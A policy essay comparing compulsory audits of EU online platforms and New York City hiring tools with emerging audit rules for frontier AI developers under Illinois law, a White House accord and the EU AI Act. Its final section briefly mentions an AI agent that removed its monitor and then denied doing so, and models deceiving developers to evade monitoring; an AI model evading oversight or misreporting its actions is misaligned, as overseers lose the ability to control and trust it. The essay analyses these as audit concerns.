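The Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some duties are fairly concrete, such as promptly telling people what the platform decided about content they reported. Others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

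Each platform pays for its own audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms. The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complies, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The law allows three opinions, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative", so a platform can fail its audit, unlike an employer in New York. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

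KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the system looks. These are the opinions on individual obligations:

| Opinion | Reports of 2024 | Reports of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Even so, 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 round received a negative overall opinion.

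Auditors reached much clearer conclusions about the concrete duties. In 2025, 87% of their opinions were positive on whether platforms had kept the documents behind their risk assessments. On whether platforms had taken suitable measures against the risks, 30% were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, and in 17% of cases the auditor couldn't conclude. Auditors also failed platforms on a concrete duty, with 43% of opinions negative on the duty to notify people promptly about decisions and explain how to challenge them.

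### Where auditors declined to conclude

Auditors often gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, in the first round, the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence that the auditors had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law and points out that an audit is especially useful where a regulator suspects a violation.

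The auditors were probably also reluctant because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them, as Albert (2025) suggests in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte, which together did 17 of the first 19 audits, had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow that advice. It gave X negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risks, partly because X had not properly examined how its recommendation software and advertising contributed to those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

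Services can legally change auditors, but of the 19 that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had switched. X's choice resembles what happened in Gujarat under the old system, where plants could switch to a more lenient audit firm.

When the Commission adopted its audit rules, it wanted reports to give a clear opinion on compliance, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had still not formally addressed the practice of withholding an opinion. The Commission and national regulators did search the first round of reports for the most prominent and recurrent risks, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

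### Whose definitions the auditors used

Even when auditors reached a conclusion, they often relied on a criterion the platform had supplied. EY's contract with Meta barred EY from giving opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Facebook took "without undue delay" in one provision to mean within 72 hours. It defined people who "frequently" post illegal content as those with at least seven violations in a year, and it then blocked them in the region for 24 hours. Holznagel considers that threshold surprisingly lenient, but found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

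The auditors also did little testing of their own. Platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting for this didn't stay switched on. EY's report did not mention the problem. Platforms must also confirm that they have received a complaint, and EY described inspecting one submission to check this. Platforms have to give auditors all relevant data, including data about their algorithms, but EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on how the algorithms were designed or worked.

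These auditors had a legal right to far more inside access than the Gender Shades researchers had, but used it mainly to check documents and procedures. Goodman and Tréhu had warned in 2022 that the law would allow this.

### Whether the platforms improved

The share of negative opinions nearly halved between the two rounds, and some platforms probably fixed problems. Negative opinions on the public ad libraries that platforms must maintain fell from about 63% to 19%. But the overall percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so X's results improved without any change at X when BDO gave no opinion on duties that FTI had judged negatively. KPMG also found limited evidence that platforms' fixes to content moderation would last.

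The audits weren't designed to show whether users are safer. Liberties, a civil-liberties organisation, compared two rounds of the risk assessments behind the audits and found no meaningful change in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

The third round is appearing now, though some companies had yet to publish as of 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which give auditors a clearer standard. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

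AI chatbots are about to come under the audit requirement. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that it has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. Services start publishing their audit reports in the second year, so the first public audit of ChatGPT is probably due in 2028.

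### Vague duties and weak enforcement

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A required calculation with no pass mark | Legal duties, some of them so broad that platforms supplied the definitions |
| Access | Left to the auditor, who often can't examine the vendor's software or training data | All relevant data, including data about algorithms |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with no central collection | The risk assessment, the audit report and the platform's response, with sensitive details removed |
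| Penalties | $500 to $1,500 a day for breaking the rules, but nothing for a poor ratio | Fines from the Commission based on its own findings, such as €120 million for X and €550 million for AliExpress |

Better drafting could fix some of these failures. New York could set a ratio below which an employer must justify a tool or stop using it. It could also require every employer that screens applicants with software to declare whether the law applies and why, so that failing to declare would be a violation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency for a public collection, which would stop them from quietly replacing an audit. The European Commission could write guidelines for other broad risks like those it wrote for the protection of children.

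But clearer duties would not have been enough. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems where the city, applying the same rules, had found one. The gaps in EY's audit of Facebook included the duty to notify people promptly, one of the more concrete duties. X could also have replaced its auditor under a more exact law.

No one yet knows whether compulsory audits reduce harm. Nobody systematically measured New York's hiring tools before the law, and the employers with the worst results may be the ones that published nothing. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in the city. Its applicants may be no better off, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

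## Why frontier AI audits are still at an early stage

New York City and the EU required audits before auditors had settled how to do them. Audits of frontier developers face the same problem, with fewer people able to do the work. An established audit practice has trained people, suitable tools, a right to see the evidence, oversight of the auditors, and criteria that different auditors apply in the same way. Frontier AI auditing has only parts of this. Illinois was the first US state to require such audits, and the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

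### Criteria and standards

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, reviewed research on audits that cover not only the model but also how a system's parts, users and surroundings work together. One example would be an audit of the online shop's support agent that checked whether the model, the permission check and the customer database still worked together after an update. The reviewers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified, 38 of which proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

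The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities, from robustness to trust. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Two auditors who took their methods from this literature could both report on a product's "robustness" but measure different things. Some researchers also measured less than they claimed. One team set out to audit AI systems that identify melanoma, but measured only how well the model classified images.

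The review probably makes the field look less mature than it now is. The reviewers searched in November 2024, before METR's reviews of frontier developers, and mainly used academic databases, where a new method is easier to publish than a routine audit. Only 17 of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The reviewers also excluded existing international standards.

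The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can have an outside body certify that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifying bodies themselves, including the competence of their auditors. An audit practice needs common criteria and a way to judge who may apply them, and together the two standards supply both.

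An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, showing that the company has a process for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, and that it follows the process. The shop could hold one even while its agent was giving addresses to impostors, as long as it had assessed that risk and had a procedure for dealing with violations. No comparable standard sets how often a frontier model may violate a constraint, or what evidence a developer needs before release.

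### Auditors, tools and access

Independent auditors in aerospace must complete training in the industry's quality standard before they can certify anyone. In the scoping review, fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and those that did rarely stated the auditor's qualifications or position. In about two-thirds of the documents, people in several roles, such as developers, doctors and users, shared the work. Several perspectives can improve an audit, but the documents often didn't make clear who was responsible for the conclusion. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

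*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work. The researchers surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten industry leaders. Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. Without something like accreditation, companies and regulators have to judge auditors mostly by reputation.

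Auditors also lack some of the tools they need. Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 audit practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and compared their needs with the available tools. Many tools helped to set standards or evaluate systems, but fewer helped to discover harms or get a company to act on the findings. According to a 2025 count cited in the scoping review, 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

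Even with good tools, auditors need records to examine. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. Healthcare has clearer and better-enforced rules about which records to keep. If nobody at an AI company wrote down how it selected and cleaned its training data, an auditor may be unable to find out a year later.

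Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the scoping review were internal, perhaps because employees already had access that outsiders lacked. Outside evaluators of frontier models have so far seen only what each company agreed to show them. By contrast, regulators participating in an international audit programme for medical devices get full access to the systems under audit, even though device makers, like AI companies, have trade secrets.

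Nobody routinely checks the work of frontier AI auditors the way a public board checks the work of US financial auditors. In California, 2025 versions of two bills proposed partial remedies. AB 1405 would have the state keep a public register of AI auditors and accept reports of misconduct by them, though the register wouldn't test their competence. SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would strengthen the incentive to get certified, but a lenient certifier could weaken an injured person's claim.

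### Illinois's yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond both. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

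The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations would fall outside the definition,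 as would the shop's agent.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks from using its models internally. At least once a year, it must update the framework as needed. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

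The developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this part of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, but the disclosure and whistleblower duties start a year earlier.

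The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists, which would widen the choice of auditors. But the specialists might then be junior to partners who can't judge their work. The Act doesn't require licensing, accreditation or rotation of auditors.

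Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or a commercial partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would. The developer still chooses the auditor and can decline to hire it again.

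The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. METR didn't have this legal right at Anthropic. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests that the auditor runs. An auditor could argue that "materials" include access to the model, but a developer could disagree. Employees may also hesitate to talk to an auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to an auditor. Other whistleblower law might protect them, but after OpenAI's dismissals, few employees would want to be the first to test it.

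The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, the methods and kinds of information the auditor used, the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature. These requirements go further than New York City's and will let readers see whether an audit consisted mostly of reading policies.

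Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But the developer makes the redactions, and the Act entitles the two state offices only to the redacted version. The Act also does not require the auditor to confirm that the published text is still a fair account.

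A company violates the Act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

### Compliance with a weak framework

An Illinois auditor has to check whether the developer follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to describe how they approach each of ten subjects, but set no minimum standard for most of them.

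Suppose one developer promises to ask each new model 300 questions about making weapons, and to release it only if it refuses them all. The auditor confirms that staff asked the questions and the model refused, so the developer has complied, although even under ideal conditions 300 clean tests are compatible with a violation rate of up to 1%. A second developer promises 300,000 questions and asks 250,000. Its evidence is far stronger, but its audit report may list a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Because falling short of a promise can lead to a penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less.

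An auditor could still assess adequacy indirectly. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could report that nobody with the power to delay a release understood the test results. A framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, so the auditor can check who did the review and what evidence they had. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the first developer announced that its model could not help with weapons, the auditor could object that 300 questions don't support the claim, though the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

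Publishing a framework also helps, because outsiders can read and criticise it. They can point out, for example, that 300 questions are too few, but they may not know what the company found when it asked more questions.

One argument for leaving adequacy out of audits is that auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, so the developer could dispute an unfavourable opinion as one firm's taste. Legislators could get around this by requiring an opinion without attaching a penalty to it. The auditor would list the serious risks that the framework omits and the promises too vague to check, and the developer would have to publish a reply. Readers could then tell whether the promises a company keeps are demanding or easy.

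### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

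*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". The companies have some reason to watch each other, since one company's disaster could bring regulation for all of them. But they can't see each other's internal controls, and each benefits if nobody examines its own too closely.

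The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

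That sequence lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has the standards it will be audited against. Hiring the auditor early might help if the auditor points out which draft standards are too vague to test. It could also compromise the audit, because an auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own work.

The dated commitments don't specify what the auditor must examine, what access it gets, when it must finish, or what happens if the controls fail, and they don't cover publication. Avani Desai complained that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what makes them independent, and her complaint still applies. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they might be able to meet the deadline by renaming an existing arrangement.

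| | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Voluntary |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028, with no deadline for finishing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for finishing |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with part of the Act and the company's own framework | Whether the company's internal controls work |
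| Auditor | Competent, with no financial interest and no fee tied to the result | "Independent", without a definition |
| Who gets the report | The public and two state offices, after redaction | The company's board committee |

The accord does include the better question of whether controls work. That is closer to what the public wants to know than whether a company followed its own document. A good auditor could answer it by arranging a violation, as in the shop example, and seeing whether the controls stopped it. But the answer is of little use to the public if only the board sees it.

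### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU requires outside assessment of some AI products, but not in the same form for the models that frontier developers train. Under the AI Act, organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, including some that identify people from their faces or fingerprints. These organisations examine technical documents and may test the system. Member states designate them, which gives them official recognition that assessors in Illinois lack.

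The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code also allows for a possible shortage of evaluators by exempting companies that have looked for a qualified one and failed to find one.

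The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. In that case the company doesn't choose the evaluator.

The EU's outside evaluators measure what a model can do, while an auditor in Illinois checks whether the company kept its promises, so each would miss things the other might catch. For example, an EU evaluator could find that a model gives useful help with a weapon but wouldn't necessarily learn that managers had overruled the safety team. The Illinois auditor could learn this but has no clear right to test the model.

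### Audits first or standards first

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that a profession won't form until somebody has to buy its services. Accounting firms won't train many people in frontier safety for a few voluntary clients. Auditors also learn which criteria work by trying to apply them. In Britain, compulsory company audits came before an organised accounting profession, and in the EU, the first platform audits came before the guidelines on protecting children. Waiting would also leave companies to judge their own safety while their models improve.

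Those who want standards first can point to New York City, where employers paid for audits that had no pass mark and often omitted many applicants. In the EU, platforms filled gaps in the law with their own definitions. Early audit methods can also be hard to change, because a firm that has sold one method for three years has an interest in it becoming the standard. A sudden requirement may also bring in auditors who know how to produce reports but not how to test a model. Manheim and colleagues called for a permanent standards board to address this sort of confusion.

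The evidence from New York and the EU is a stronger argument against vague laws than against early ones. Without waiting for better science, lawmakers can already settle such questions as who may audit, which records a developer must keep, whether the auditor may interview staff and run tests, and who approves redactions. Financial auditing and aviation offer many models for these rules. Lawmakers can't yet decide how much testing is enough for a constraint on weapons, or how to measure whether a model hides its abilities. Audits could begin under firm rules on the first group of questions while auditors gather evidence on the second.

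Illinois comes fairly close to this. The Act settles part of the first group and leaves about a year to fill the gaps before audits begin. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for frontier safety. If that is still true in January 2028, each firm will have to choose its own standards.

### What the first reports would have to show

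A useful audit finding would state the criterion alongside the evidence, since readers learn very little from being told that a developer "substantially complied." For example, if a framework required a safety committee to approve every release, the auditor could report that the company released seven models, that the committee approved six in advance and the seventh two days late, and that this finding rests on minutes and four interviews. The report would also give the version of the framework, list the internal models the auditor examined, and separate the auditor's own tests from results the company supplied. It should list the questions the auditor couldn't answer and state whether any conclusion depends on redacted evidence.

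With reports like that, researchers could check whether auditors' methods are already similar enough. They could compare how different firms judged compliance with promises that several developers make, such as testing for cyberattack skills before release. Better still, a state could pay a second firm to audit one developer from the same records without seeing the first report. If the two firms often disagreed about whether the developer had complied, or had used incompatible tests, those who want standards first would have a strong case. Agreement would favour requiring audits now, unless the firms had simply accepted the same company statements.

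Illinois could also compare audits with later incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident came from a weakness that existed during the last audit, investigators could check whether the auditor had noticed it, lacked access to it, or not looked for it. The emergency management agency's first yearly report, due by 1 January 2029, must include combined, anonymous information about the incidents the agency has reviewed, and can recommend changes to the law.

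There may be too few incidents to learn much from. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes about. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It isn't clear whether the OpenAI agent that removed its monitor and then denied it would have qualified. A record of near misses, with a much lower threshold, would give auditors and their critics more to compare. There are also few developers to compare. If only the six companies that signed the accord had to be audited, Illinois would get six reports a year, and it could take several years to tell whether a method was weak or one auditor had a bad year.
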